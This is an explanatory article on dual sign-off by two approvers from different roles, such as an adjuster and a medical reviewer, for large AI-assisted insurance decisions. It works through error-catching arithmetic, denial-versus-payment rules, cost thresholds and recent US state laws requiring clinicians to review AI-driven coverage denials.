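# Requiring two human approvers from different roles for high-value insurance decisions made with AI

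## How insurance decisions are made, and where AI and two approvers come in

Insurers make two broad kinds of decision. In underwriting, they decide whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. In claims handling, they decide what to pay when a customer, or someone a customer has harmed, reports a loss. Insurers have long used software for parts of both, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose answers to employees, such as paying a certain amount, refusing a treatment or declining an applicant. Here, an AI recommendation means a proposed decision, amount or score that software gives to a human who must decide.

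Some insurers want more than one person to approve decisions in costly cases. Under dual sign-off, a decision takes effect only when two named people have each approved it. The two may do the same job at different ranks, or they may hold distinct roles, with different qualifications and different questions to answer about the same case. A common pairing in injury claims is an adjuster and a medical reviewer. The adjuster, an employee or contractor of the insurer, investigates the claim and decides coverage and amount. The medical reviewer, a physician, nurse or other clinician, judges the medical questions for the insurer.

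### A $400,000 injury claim

In an invented case, a delivery van runs a red light and hits a car. The car's driver, a 46-year-old warehouse worker, injures her back, has spinal disc surgery and has not returned to work. She claims against the van owner's liability insurer, the company that pays for harm the van does to others. The adjuster she deals with therefore works for the other side, as is usual after an accident, according to the legal publisher Nolo. Claims like hers are now a large part of auto insurance. Jergler (2026) reported in *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* that payouts for bodily injury had passed payouts for vehicle damage for the first time.

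Some months after the crash her lawyer sends a demand package: a letter asking for $650,000, with 900 pages of medical records, bills and wage statements behind it. The insurer's software reads the package along with the policy, the police report and the adjuster's notes. It produces:

- a summary of the file, with a timeline of injuries and treatment
- a coverage finding: the policy was in force, the driver had permission to use the van, no exclusion applies, and the policy pays up to $1 million
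- a proposed settlement of $400,000, made up of $120,000 for medical bills so far, $60,000 for lost wages, $90,000 for a second operation that her surgeon expects, and $130,000 for pain and suffering, all on the assumption that the van's driver was wholly at fault
- a fraud flag: low risk overall, with a note that one clinic's billing looks unusual

Products on the market come close to this. The data company Verisk describes a tool for injury claims that summarizes demand packages, checks a claims database for signs of fraud, scores medical providers on their billing patterns and shows the adjuster a recommended range and next steps. Enlyte's *Medical Records Summarization* advertises summaries that AI organizes and clinicians review. In September 2026, CLARA Analytics launched a product that assigns a team of AI agents to a complex injury claim from the first report to its resolution. According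 to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), the company says that adjusters stay in control of decisions. These descriptions all come from sellers, and they don't show how carefully adjusters review a recommendation before agreeing to it.

Insurers that use AI have normally left the decision with the adjuster. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, surveyed 193 insurers about their use of AI. They most commonly used claims models to inform adjusters, which 96 companies did. Fifty companies used models to determine settlement amounts, nine to approve claims and none to deny them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*. The survey is some years old, and vendors now advertise much more automation. For example, Shift Technology said in a statement carried by Claims Journal that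 early users of its new claims product report a 60% overall automation rate.

### What each of the two approvers decides

The $400,000 is a single number, but it rests on several judgments, and few people have the training to make all of them.

The adjuster has to determine coverage, liability and amount. Coverage depends on whether the policy applies to this van, this driver and this date. Liability depends on who caused the crash and whether the injured driver contributed to it. The adjuster estimates the amount from the wage records and what similar claims have settled for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, a US government guide to the occupation, also lists making sure that claims are not fraudulent among an adjuster's duties, so the adjuster handles the note about the clinic's billing too.

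The medical reviewer assesses whether the crash damaged the disc or years of lifting boxes had already done so. The reviewer also assesses how much the injury limits the claimant and for how long, whether the first operation was reasonable, and whether she will need a second.

Either set of answers can change the estimate. Suppose a witness persuades the adjuster that the claimant was speeding and bears 20% of the fault. Where the law reduces damages in proportion to fault, $400,000 becomes $320,000. Suppose instead that the medical reviewer finds no support in the records for a second operation. Removing its $90,000 cost leaves $310,000. If both are right, the claim is worth 80% of $310,000, or $248,000. The estimate can also be too low, for example if the software's summary left out a scan showing nerve damage. The medical reviewer is more likely than the adjuster to notice that omission,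 but has no special insight into who had the green light.

In practice, the adjuster's and medical reviewer's jobs overlap somewhat. O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, a US Labor Department list of occupational tasks, includes reviewing medical treatment records, and a senior injury adjuster will have learned a good deal of medicine. Adjusters also already consult outside experts, including physicians, engineers, lawyers and accountants, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But an adjuster can choose not to consult a physician, ask only a narrow question or disregard the answer. Dual sign-off takes away that freedom, because the insurer cannot make the offer until the medical reviewer approves it.

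### Authority limits and the manager's signature

Large claims needed a second signature long before AI. Every adjuster has an authority limit, the largest amount they may approve alone. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog by a lawyer who represents policyholders, puts the typical limit for property claims at a few thousand dollars for a new adjuster and perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 for an experienced one. Anything larger goes to a supervisor, a claims manager or a committee. Insurers usually keep the exact limits confidential. They write them into claims manuals and into payment software that blocks any payment above the user's limit.

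Our adjuster almost certainly cannot settle the claim for $400,000 on her own, whatever the software recommends. Normally, she writes up the claim and sends it to her superiors. L2 Insurance Consulting advises that adjusters who ask for authority should be ready to explain their coverage reasoning to their supervisor, that person's supervisor and, if necessary, the next one up.

That makes two, three or four signatures, all from people with similar training who are looking at much the same argument. A claims manager has more experience than the adjuster and may be quicker to see that the sum is out of line with other settlements. But the manager may know no more than the adjuster about whether the crash damaged the disc, and both may be relying on the same software summary. Dual sign-off with distinct roles sends the case to someone in another profession, in addition to or instead of someone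 more senior. How much that helps depends on whether the two approvers tend to miss the same errors.

Extra approvals also take time. A columnist at WorkCompCentral, a workers' compensation news service, describes policies under which the adjuster needs the insured employer's permission for settlements or reserves (money set aside for a claim) above a set limit. The columnist has seen that limit set at $10,000, and complains that adjusters then spend so much effort seeking authority that they struggle to handle the file. The policyholders' lawyer similarly complains that claimants argue over estimates with someone who has no power to agree.

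### Proposing a payment and approving it

All this rests on an older principle, that nobody should both propose a payment and approve it. Auditors call it segregation of duties. Bankers talk about a maker, who creates the request, and a checker, who approves it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, first issued its standards for internal control in 1983, according to *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2024), a draft of the current edition. Under the current edition, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, managers divide authorizing, processing, recording and reviewing among different people so that no individual controls all the key parts of a transaction. The standards bind federal agencies and not private insurers, but the same reasoning applies to them.

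The principle aims to prevent fraud and catch honest errors. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for Citi's business customers, explains that a second person makes it harder for an employee to steal or for an outsider with a stolen password to withdraw money, and may also spot a mistyped account number. In a claims department, an adjuster might commit fraud by inflating settlements for a friendly lawyer, or make an honest error by misreading a surgeon's note.

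Preventing fraud and catching errors require different kinds of second approver. To prevent fraud, the second approver mainly needs to have no part in the scheme, so a manager or a colleague on the same team will do. This protection is limited because, as GAO concedes, two employees can collude. To catch an error, the second approver has to know enough to see it, and a colleague on the same team may not. The GAO standards allow for approval by "multiple levels or units" when a transaction carries more risk. A manager is another level and a medical reviewer is another unit, and the medical reviewer seems the better choice for catching medical errors.

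When AI is used, the software becomes the maker, and the adjuster and medical reviewer are both nominally checkers. But the adjuster took the witness statements and decided which documents went into the file, so she is partly checking her own work. A dishonest adjuster could steer the recommendation by leaving records out, and an honest one could do the same by accident. The medical reviewer therefore needs to be able to open the original records as well as the summary. GAO says in a related footnote that when an agency relies on AI to inform or carry out decisions, its managers should design controls for the risks in the AI's input data.

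### Other kinds of insurance decision

For decisions other than injury claims, the second approver's role changes, and sometimes the order of the two roles does too. The pairings below are examples, since insurers divide the work differently.

| Decision | First approver's question | Second approver's question |
|---|---|---|
| Property claim | Adjuster: does the policy cover this loss, and what will repairs cost? | Engineer or building specialist: what caused the damage, and can the structure be saved? |
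| Injury claim | Adjuster: who was at fault, does the policy apply, and what is the claim worth? | Medical reviewer: did the accident cause the injury, how bad is it, and what treatment does it need? |
| Health coverage | Clinician: does this patient need this care? | Coverage specialist, or a clinician in the relevant specialty: does the plan include it, or does the first clinician's judgment hold up? |
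| Disability claim | Claims examiner: does the claimant meet the policy's definition of disability? | Medical reviewer, sometimes with a job specialist: what work can this person still do? |
| Underwriting | Underwriter: should the company take this risk, and at what price? | Physician for life insurance, engineer for a large building: how likely is the loss? |

Health coverage differs most from the van case because the insurer often has to settle a medical question before it can decide what to pay. KFF, a health policy research organization, describes the stages in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Prior authorization is an insurer's decision, before treatment, whether to cover it. Claims review usually comes after treatment and determines whether and how much the insurer pays. Utilization review is the insurer's assessment, before, during or after treatment,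 of whether care is medically necessary. Many of the laws KFF describes require a clinician to decide denials on medical grounds, so the law often already requires a medical reviewer as one approver, and what remains is to decide who the other should be.

In underwriting, no loss has happened yet, so both approvers are judging a forecast. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) describes models that estimate the chance of a loss for an individual house from facts such as its type, roof age and location, whereas older methods relied on broad groups. A physician can check a forecast about a heart condition against medical knowledge, but it is less clear what expertise a second approver would need to challenge a score based on patterns in claims history that no human had noticed. A data specialist might be a better choice for that than another underwriter.

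### What makes a case high-value

Amount is the simplest test, and a computer can apply it. *Approval workflows*, fraud guidance from the New Zealand Serious Fraud Office, gives the example of a system that automatically assigns higher-value claims to a specified approver. An insurer could send every settlement above $250,000 to two people, which would include the van case.

A threshold based only on payments, however, would miss denials of large claims. Suppose the software had recommended paying the warehouse worker nothing, on the ground that her disc was already damaged. The proposed payment would be zero, which is below every authority limit, so one person could close the case. The rule therefore has to count the amount at stake, here the $650,000 she asked for. It also has to add up partial payments, or an adjuster could avoid the threshold by settling a large claim in small pieces.

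Some decisions are hard to reverse, which is a separate reason to require a second approver. An insurer that overpays a settlement seldom gets the money back. A claimant who accepts a settlement normally signs a release giving up any further claim, so she cannot reopen the case if she discovers nerve damage a year later. By contrast, paying one month of disability benefit commits the insurer to little, because it can review the claim the next month. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which work before the event, from detective controls, which find the problem afterward. Dual sign-off is preventive, and it is easiest to justify where finding the problem afterward would be too late.

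A wrong denial can also harm the claimant, and the harm may have little to do with the sum involved. An adverse decision is a decision to deny, reduce or delay what the claimant or patient asked for. Refusing a $9,000 course of cancer treatment saves the insurer less than cutting 3% from the van settlement, but could do far more harm. Insurers have no strong financial reason to design approval rules around this harm on their own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the goal of an insurance company's adjusters is to save the company as much money as possible. A dual sign-off rule that covers large payments but not denials mainly protects the insurer.

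### Two signatures and two checks

Two approvals do not guarantee that two people checked the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough against other evidence. For example, an adjuster sees that the AI recommends $400,000, finds the figure plausible and reads the file for reasons to agree. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. The adjuster may assume that the medical reviewer will catch any problem, while the reviewer assumes that the adjuster already has.

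One possible remedy is blind review, in which a reviewer decides without seeing an earlier opinion. The medical reviewer might decide whether the claimant needs a second operation before learning that the AI has included the cost of one. Alternatively, the reviewer might see the AI's recommendation but not whether the adjuster has approved it.

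## What a second approver can add in theory

Suppose for now that both approvers do check, and that neither influences the other. An approver's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the approver notices and stops. If one approver has catch rate *a* and the other has catch rate *b*, the first misses a share 1 − *a* of the errors, and the second misses a share 1 − *b* of those. An error therefore gets past both with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

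If an insurer's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors stops 30 and lets 20 through. These numbers are invented, as are all later ones without a source. A second reviewer with the same catch rate stops 12 of those 20, leaving 8. The second reviewer does as much work as the first but catches fewer than half as many errors, because fewer are left to find. A third would catch about five of the remaining eight.

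Hospitals have used the same multiplication to defend double-checking of medicines. *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003), a column for Canadian hospital pharmacists, reprints a calculation by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organization. If a pharmacy makes errors in 5% of the prescriptions it fills, and a checker misses 5% of those errors, 0.25% of prescriptions reach the patient with an error.

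The multiplication is valid only if people work as hard in pairs as they do alone. If sharing the task cuts each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 40%, then 60% of 60% of the errors get through, which is 18 of the 50. The insurer pays two people to catch two more errors than one person would alone. If both catch rates fell below about 37%, the pair would do worse than the single reviewer. A moderate loss of effort is therefore enough to cancel most of the benefit, though only experiments can show how much effort people lose in pairs.

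### Errors that both reviewers miss

Two reviewers can work carefully and without conferring and still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy, such as a payment above the policy limit, and 25 are hard, such as a scan missing from the medical summary. Each reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, so the average catch rate is still 60%. Both reviewers miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, so about 12.5 errors get through, compared with 8 when every error was equally hard.

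Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a general version of this for people looking for faults in computer programs. Unless every fault is equally hard to find, repeating the same kind of check misses more faults than multiplying the miss rates of the individual checks predicts. A fault that one check missed is probably hard to find, so another check of the same kind will probably miss it too.

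Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the correction as a formula for a human expert and a computer aid looking for cancer in breast X-rays. Applied to two reviewers, it becomes:

probability that both miss = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two reviewers' chances of missing an error rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero if difficulty for one reviewer is unrelated to difficulty for the other. In the example with easy and hard errors, it is 0.09, so the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, or 12.5 errors in 50.

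Some shared mistakes come mainly from the materials, not the people. David U separates errors that arise in one person's mind, which a colleague is unlikely to repeat, from errors that the task itself makes likely, for example through a badly displayed decimal point. In an example from the column, a pharmacist correctly calculated that an infant needed 0.068 mL of a drug but typed 0.68. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation, also got 0.068, then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. Similarly, an AI summary that leaves out a scan could mislead both the adjuster and the medical reviewer in the van case, however carefully they read it.

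Reviewers may also agree because one copies the other, and it can be hard to tell this afterward from both finding the same cases difficult. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a simulation study of organizations that mix people and AI agents, describes a case with two reviewers in which the public records look the same either way. Suppose the 50 errors are all equally hard to catch, but the medical reviewer sees the adjuster's decision and copies it in three of every eight cases. Again, 12.5 errors get past both. Each reviewer still appears to catch 60%, and they disagree exactly as often as in the example with easy and hard errors. Hiding the adjuster's decision would reduce the 12.5 to 8 if copying is the cause, but would change nothing if the cause is that some errors are harder to catch. An insurer can only tell which problem it has by hiding the decision in some cases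 and comparing the results.

AI can also copy people's opinions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which clinicians and a language model diagnosed the same patients. In 58 sampled cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The software in the van case reads the adjuster's notes before making a recommendation. If the recommendation repeats her opinion from those notes, she may take it as confirmation.

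In principle, an insurer could measure how far its reviewers' errors overlap. Amoei and colleagues propose such an audit for hospitals, comparing a clinician's errors with an AI's on the same cases. In their invented example, the clinician gets 9.5% of 1,000 cases wrong and the AI 7.5%. Both are wrong in 15 cases, whereas independent errors would coincide in about 7. They suggest that a hospital might refuse a tool if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. But shared errors are rare, so the audit needs many cases. Even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An insurer that sends only its largest injury claims to two people could take years to accumulate that many cases.

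Software could give the second opinion more cheaply than a person. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. When one model judged the same item several times, its mistakes coincided almost completely, and a majority of three runs was barely better than a single run. Models from different families shared fewer mistakes, but their errors still had a correlation of about 0.6. So asking the claims software to check its own recommendation should add very little. Another company's model should add more, though less than its accuracy alone would suggest.

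### Why a different profession helps

Now suppose that 30 of the 50 errors concern coverage and 20 concern medicine, and that each specialist catches 80% of the errors in their own field and 10% of those in the other.

| Who reviews | Coverage errors missed (of 30) | Medical errors missed (of 20) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjuster | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Two adjusters | 1.2 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
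| An adjuster and a medical reviewer | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9 |

A second adjuster mostly rechecks coverage questions that the first one handled well, and knows no more medicine than the first. A medical reviewer focuses on the 18 errors that the first adjuster was unlikely to notice.

On her own, the medical reviewer would catch 19 of the 50 errors, while an adjuster would catch 26. An insurer that chose its second approver by overall accuracy would therefore pick another adjuster and let through nearly twice as many errors as it would with the medical reviewer. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a computer aid that is especially good at detecting the cancers human readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it is much worse at detecting most others.

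Multiplying average miss rates overestimates how many errors the adjuster and medical reviewer will both miss. It gives about 15, but they miss 9. For two adjusters it gives about 12, and they miss 17. Littlewood and colleagues showed that two different kinds of check can miss fewer faults together than independent checks would, whenever the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. The covariance in the formula is then negative.

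The result depends heavily on the inputs. If fewer than about 9 of the 50 errors were medical, two adjusters would miss fewer errors than the mixed pair. The gap also narrows if adjusters know some medicine, as senior ones do. If they catch 40% of medical errors instead of 10%, two adjusters miss 8.4 errors and the mixed pair misses 7.8, a difference that hardly justifies a physician's fee. An insurer should therefore find out which kinds of errors its software makes before deciding who should check it.

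The mixed pair also has only one person competent to check each question. Adding the medical reviewer reduces missed coverage errors only from 6 to 5.4, so a careless adjuster remains nearly as dangerous as before. Two adjusters and a medical reviewer would miss about four errors in total. That group may be the more sensible comparison for the largest claims, which a manager has to sign anyway.

### Correct recommendations held up

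Reviewers also make false stops, which means they wrongly reject or hold up correct recommendations. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 950 are correct. If one reviewer wrongly stops 5% of these, there are about 48 false stops. With two reviewers, both must approve a correct recommendation, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so false stops rise to about 93.

A second reviewer with a 60% catch rate prevents 12 more errors and adds 45 false stops. When the second reviewer objects to something the first has approved, the objection is wrong about four times in five. This can happen even with a competent reviewer, because about 900 correct recommendations and only 20 wrong ones get past the first review, so a low rate of false alarms still produces more false alarms than catches. Managers who see mostly mistaken objections may start to dismiss them all, including the correct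 ones.

At these rates, adding a second approver is worthwhile if a missed error costs at least 3.75 times as much as a false stop, before counting the reviewer's pay. For a large settlement, that threshold is easy to meet if a false stop means an hour of rereading, but much harder if the claimant's lawyer files suit while the offer waits.

### When all must approve, and when one is enough

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gives a general model of this trade-off. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and an organization's structure affects how often each error occurs. The paper compares a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, with a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. "Hierarchy" here doesn't refer to rank,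 so an adjuster and a medical reviewer of equal standing form one if both must sign.

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) gives an example in which two managers each have a 50% chance of approving any of 100 projects. If both must approve, 25 projects go ahead on average, and if either can approve, 75 do. Csaszar also ran the first large test of the theory, on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. Buying stocks is quite different from settling claims, and the model assumes that reviewers are alike and err independently. Still, the pattern held in organizations where people presumably talk to each other, defer to the boss and follow the crowd.

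Reviews also cost money, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds that cost to the model. The cost depends partly on the order of review. In a committee, everyone evaluates every project, while in the paper's hierarchy each reviewer sees only what the previous one approved, so there are fewer reviews. The saving is small for an insurer whose software is usually right. In the example, the first reviewer stops about 78 of 1,000 recommendations, so the second still has to read 922. Working in sequence saves 4% of the reviews, but the second reviewer then knows that someone has already approved every case. Having both review at the same time costs little more and keeps their judgments independent.

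### Two signatures to pay or two to deny

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, everyone in the organization wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. An insurer and a claimant want different things, so it matters a great deal which decision needs two signatures. Requiring two signatures to pay a claim protects the insurer's money because either approver can refuse alone, while requiring two to deny it protects the claimant because either approver can pay alone.

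Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims are valid and 200 are not. Each approver judges 90% of each kind correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | If one would pay and the other would deny | Valid claims denied | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver decides alone | Does not arise | 80 | 20 |
| Two must agree to pay | The insurer denies the claim | 152 | 2 |
| Two must agree to deny | The insurer pays the claim | 8 | 38 |
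| Two must agree either way | The claim stays open (180 claims) | 8, plus any among the open claims | 2, plus any among the open claims |

Requiring two people to approve a payment nearly doubles the number of valid claims that the insurer denies. An insurer could truthfully advertise that two experts review every large claim, even though its customers would be worse off than with one reviewer. With these inputs, requiring two approvals to pay is the better rule only if a wrong payment does more than four times as much harm as a wrong denial.

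Choosing how many approvals to require probably matters more than making fine adjustments for errors the approvers share. When Li and Hai based that number on the relative loss from the two kinds of mistake, instead of always using a majority, average loss in their tests fell from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also adjusting for correlated errors lowered it to 50.77. Their judges were AI models, so the exact proportions may not hold for people.

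A rule that both approvers must agree before a claim is paid or denied is not neutral while they disagree, because the claimant remains unpaid and a delay is itself an adverse decision. Unless someone settles the disagreement quickly, the rule works much like one that requires two signatures only to pay.

A third person can settle disagreements between the two approvers. If that person is as accurate as the other two, the insurer denies about 22 valid claims and pays about 6 invalid ones, with 180 extra reviews. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a variant in which a human and an AI decide separately, and a second human decides only if they disagree. On six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest, this was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed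 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It would not satisfy a dual sign-off rule, because no second person reviews the case when the first human and the AI agree. Any error they share therefore goes uncaught. The method also requires the first human to decide before seeing the AI's answer, but most claims software shows the recommendation first.

This is more complicated when the approvers have different roles. If the adjuster cuts the van settlement for shared fault and the medical reviewer removes the second operation, their changes don't conflict, and a tie-breaker who picked one of the two figures would get the claim wrong by leaving out the other change.

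A claim is payable only if the policy covers it and the accident caused the injury, so it makes sense to have a different specialist check each condition before the insurer pays. But one sound reason is enough to deny a claim. If the adjuster finds that the policy had lapsed, a physician can't usefully review that finding, and her signature on the denial adds no protection. A real second check on a denial has to come from someone competent to dispute the reason for it, such as another coverage specialist for a lapsed policy or another clinician for a finding that treatment is unnecessary. A single fixed pair of approvers therefore can't protect the insurer and the claimant equally well.

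### Setting a threshold

A second review is worth its cost when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than what the insurer spends on it. For a claim of amount *V*, that means:

*e* × *s* × *V* > *c* + *f* × *d*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the second approver catches an error that the first missed, and *s* is the share of the claim's value lost to such an error. The cost of the second review is *c*, the share of cases in which it adds a false stop is *f*, and the cost of a false stop is *d*.

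In the example with distinct roles, the medical reviewer catches 15 more errors per 1,000 cases, so *e* is 1.5%. If an error costs 30% of the claim on average, a review costs $300, and a false stop costs $400 and happens in an extra 4.5% of cases, the right-hand side is $318 and the threshold is about $71,000. On the $400,000 van claim, the expected saving is $1,800. If another adjuster replaces the medical reviewer at the same price, *e* falls to 0.66% and the threshold rises to about $161,000. If the two reviewers relax so much that the second adds only 2 catches per 1,000, as in the first example, the threshold is $530,000 and the van claim no longer qualifies.

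An insurer can estimate *c* from its payroll but will rarely know *e*, and a small change in *e* can move the threshold a lot. The share of errors may also change with the size of the claim. Software has more to get wrong in a 900-page file than in a 20-page one, which would justify a lower threshold than one based on the average error rate.

The formula also shows why the amount alone is a crude test. It has to be multiplied by the chance of an error, so a $50,000 claim with conflicting medical records may deserve a second approver more than a simple $100,000 claim. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) derives a rule of this kind for insurance fraud, using data on car theft and collision claims from a large European insurer. In the paper's model, the insurer investigates a claim when its warning signs pass a critical level, which differs between groups of customers.

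They also found that an insurer should investigate some claims even when the investigation costs more than it can expect to recover, because the risk of investigation deters other people from cheating. Their model is about dishonest customers, but similar reasoning could apply to dishonest staff. An adjuster who knows that nobody else reviews settlements below $71,000 can inflate a smaller settlement to as much as $70,000. Sending a few randomly chosen smaller claims to a second approver would make that riskier, even if most of those reviews find nothing.

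Setting the threshold too low adds expense and may also make the second check less effective. The ISMP article that David U reprints advises that, because staff are busy, a few well-placed double checks will work better than too many. ISMP's later statement, *Independent Double Checks*, calls manual double checks a weaker safeguard and says that people who rarely find a mistake come to doubt the checks' value. A medical reviewer with five files a week may catch errors that she would miss with fifty, so *e* in the formula may depend on the threshold.

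For denials, the loss has to include harm to the claimant. The $9,000 cancer treatment is far below any of these thresholds, but wrongly refusing it could do the patient $60,000 worth of harm. If so, and if a second clinician would catch a wrong refusal in 1.5% of cases, a review that costs $318 has an expected benefit of $900. If the insurer counts only its own money, the benefit is zero or less, because catching the error means paying for the treatment.

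## What laws and regulators require of human reviewers

Since 2024, many US states have passed laws on AI in health insurance. Most require a licensed clinician to make or review any denial on medical grounds. None of the laws described here requires two people to approve the same insurance decision, although a few come close. Nearly all of them concern health coverage, so they don't apply to an injury claim like the one from the van crash.

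### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025. It governs utilization review, so it covers only questions of medical necessity. It applies to health plans and to what California calls disability insurers, if they cover hospital, medical or surgical costs.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. That rule predates the bill, which added that AI may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The bill also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must use the patient's own information and may not rely solely on data about groups.

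The statute bars software from denying care at all. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarizes it less strictly, as a ban on using AI as the "sole means" of denying care. Software can presumably still recommend a denial, because the statute also regulates what information the tool's own "determination" may use.

Staff without a medical license may approve requests. When the insurer refuses a request, its letter to the patient's doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of at least one professional responsible for the decision.

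### The laws of 2026

States introduced 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), and most failed. The eight laws below passed that year, and each sets a rule about who must review decisions.

| Law | Takes effect | Decisions covered | Who must decide or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Denials of prior authorization | A licensed physician or other health professional |
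| Indiana HEA 1271 | July 1, 2026 | Cuts to a bill on medical grounds | An employee or contractor of the insurer |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | Denials and downgrades of prior authorization | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer |
| Minnesota HF 4188 | August 25, 2026 | Denials in utilization review | A licensed physician |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Denials, delays and changes in prior authorization | A clinician able to evaluate the AI's recommendation |
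| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Denials of prior authorization | Someone who knows the condition, or who consults a specialist |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | Denials in utilization review | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 1, 2027 | Denials of coverage on medical grounds | A licensed clinician or other regulated professional |

A clinical peer is, roughly, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the one who requested the treatment. In Iowa, the choice between a peer and another qualified reviewer depends on who made the request, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

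Washington's law closely follows California's. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) gives the clinician the same three things to consider. It also requires the insurer to disclose the clinician's credentials, board certifications and specialty in every denial notice. A cancer patient could then see, for example, that a dermatologist had refused her chemotherapy.

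The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires the clinician who denies a request to be competent to evaluate "any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence" in light of the patient's clinical issues. It is the only one of these laws that mentions skill in judging the software as well as the medicine, but it includes no test for that skill.

The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires anyone who refuses care on medical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The clause doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a colleague's opinion. A medical reviewer who signed only because the adjuster already had would break it. A reviewer who lacks knowledge of the condition and consults a specialist need not exercise independent medical judgment, but still may not rely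 solely on the specialist, and it's unclear what else the reviewer should contribute. Arcand (2025), in *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*, reported that Arizona passed a similar rule in 2025, requiring a physician's "individual review" and independent judgment before a denial.

Indiana's law covers downcoding, in which an insurer changes the code on a bill and pays less, for example by treating a complex consultation as a simple one. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) bars insurers from using automated tools as the sole basis for downcoding on grounds of medical necessity, unless an employee or contractor reviews the patient's medical record. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes the reviewer as a healthcare professional, but the act does not require this, so a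 billing clerk could do the review.

Illinois has also passed a downcoding law, which takes effect in 2028. It requires a person to make or review every downcoding decision, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Manatt Health describes the requirement as physician-led clinical review, which would be much more demanding.

### Approvals and denials

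Most of these laws treat approvals and denials differently. In Washington, an algorithm may approve a request, but a clinician must agree before the insurer denies one on medical grounds. If the software counts as one of two approvers, this rule requires both to agree to a denial.

In the earlier example, that rule cut denials of valid claims from 80 to 8, provided the two approvers' mistakes were independent. A clinician who always agreed with the software would uphold all 80 denials, and each would still have a clinician's name on it.

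These laws apply regardless of the amount. An insurer needs a clinician to refuse a $9,000 cancer treatment as medically unnecessary, but in Washington its software could approve a $500,000 treatment with no human involved. An insurer that wants two people to check large payments has to set that rule itself.

Whether a clinician must make the decision can also depend on the grounds for denial. Almost all the state laws concern utilization review, and KFF notes that they don't necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether the plan excludes the treatment. So an insurer may not need a clinician's decision to deny the cancer drug as excluded, even though it needs one to deny the drug as unnecessary.

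### Beyond health insurance

Florida considered a much broader rule on human review of claim denials. House Bill 527 would have applied to most insurers, including car and home insurers, as well as to workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations. The House passed it 108 to 0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

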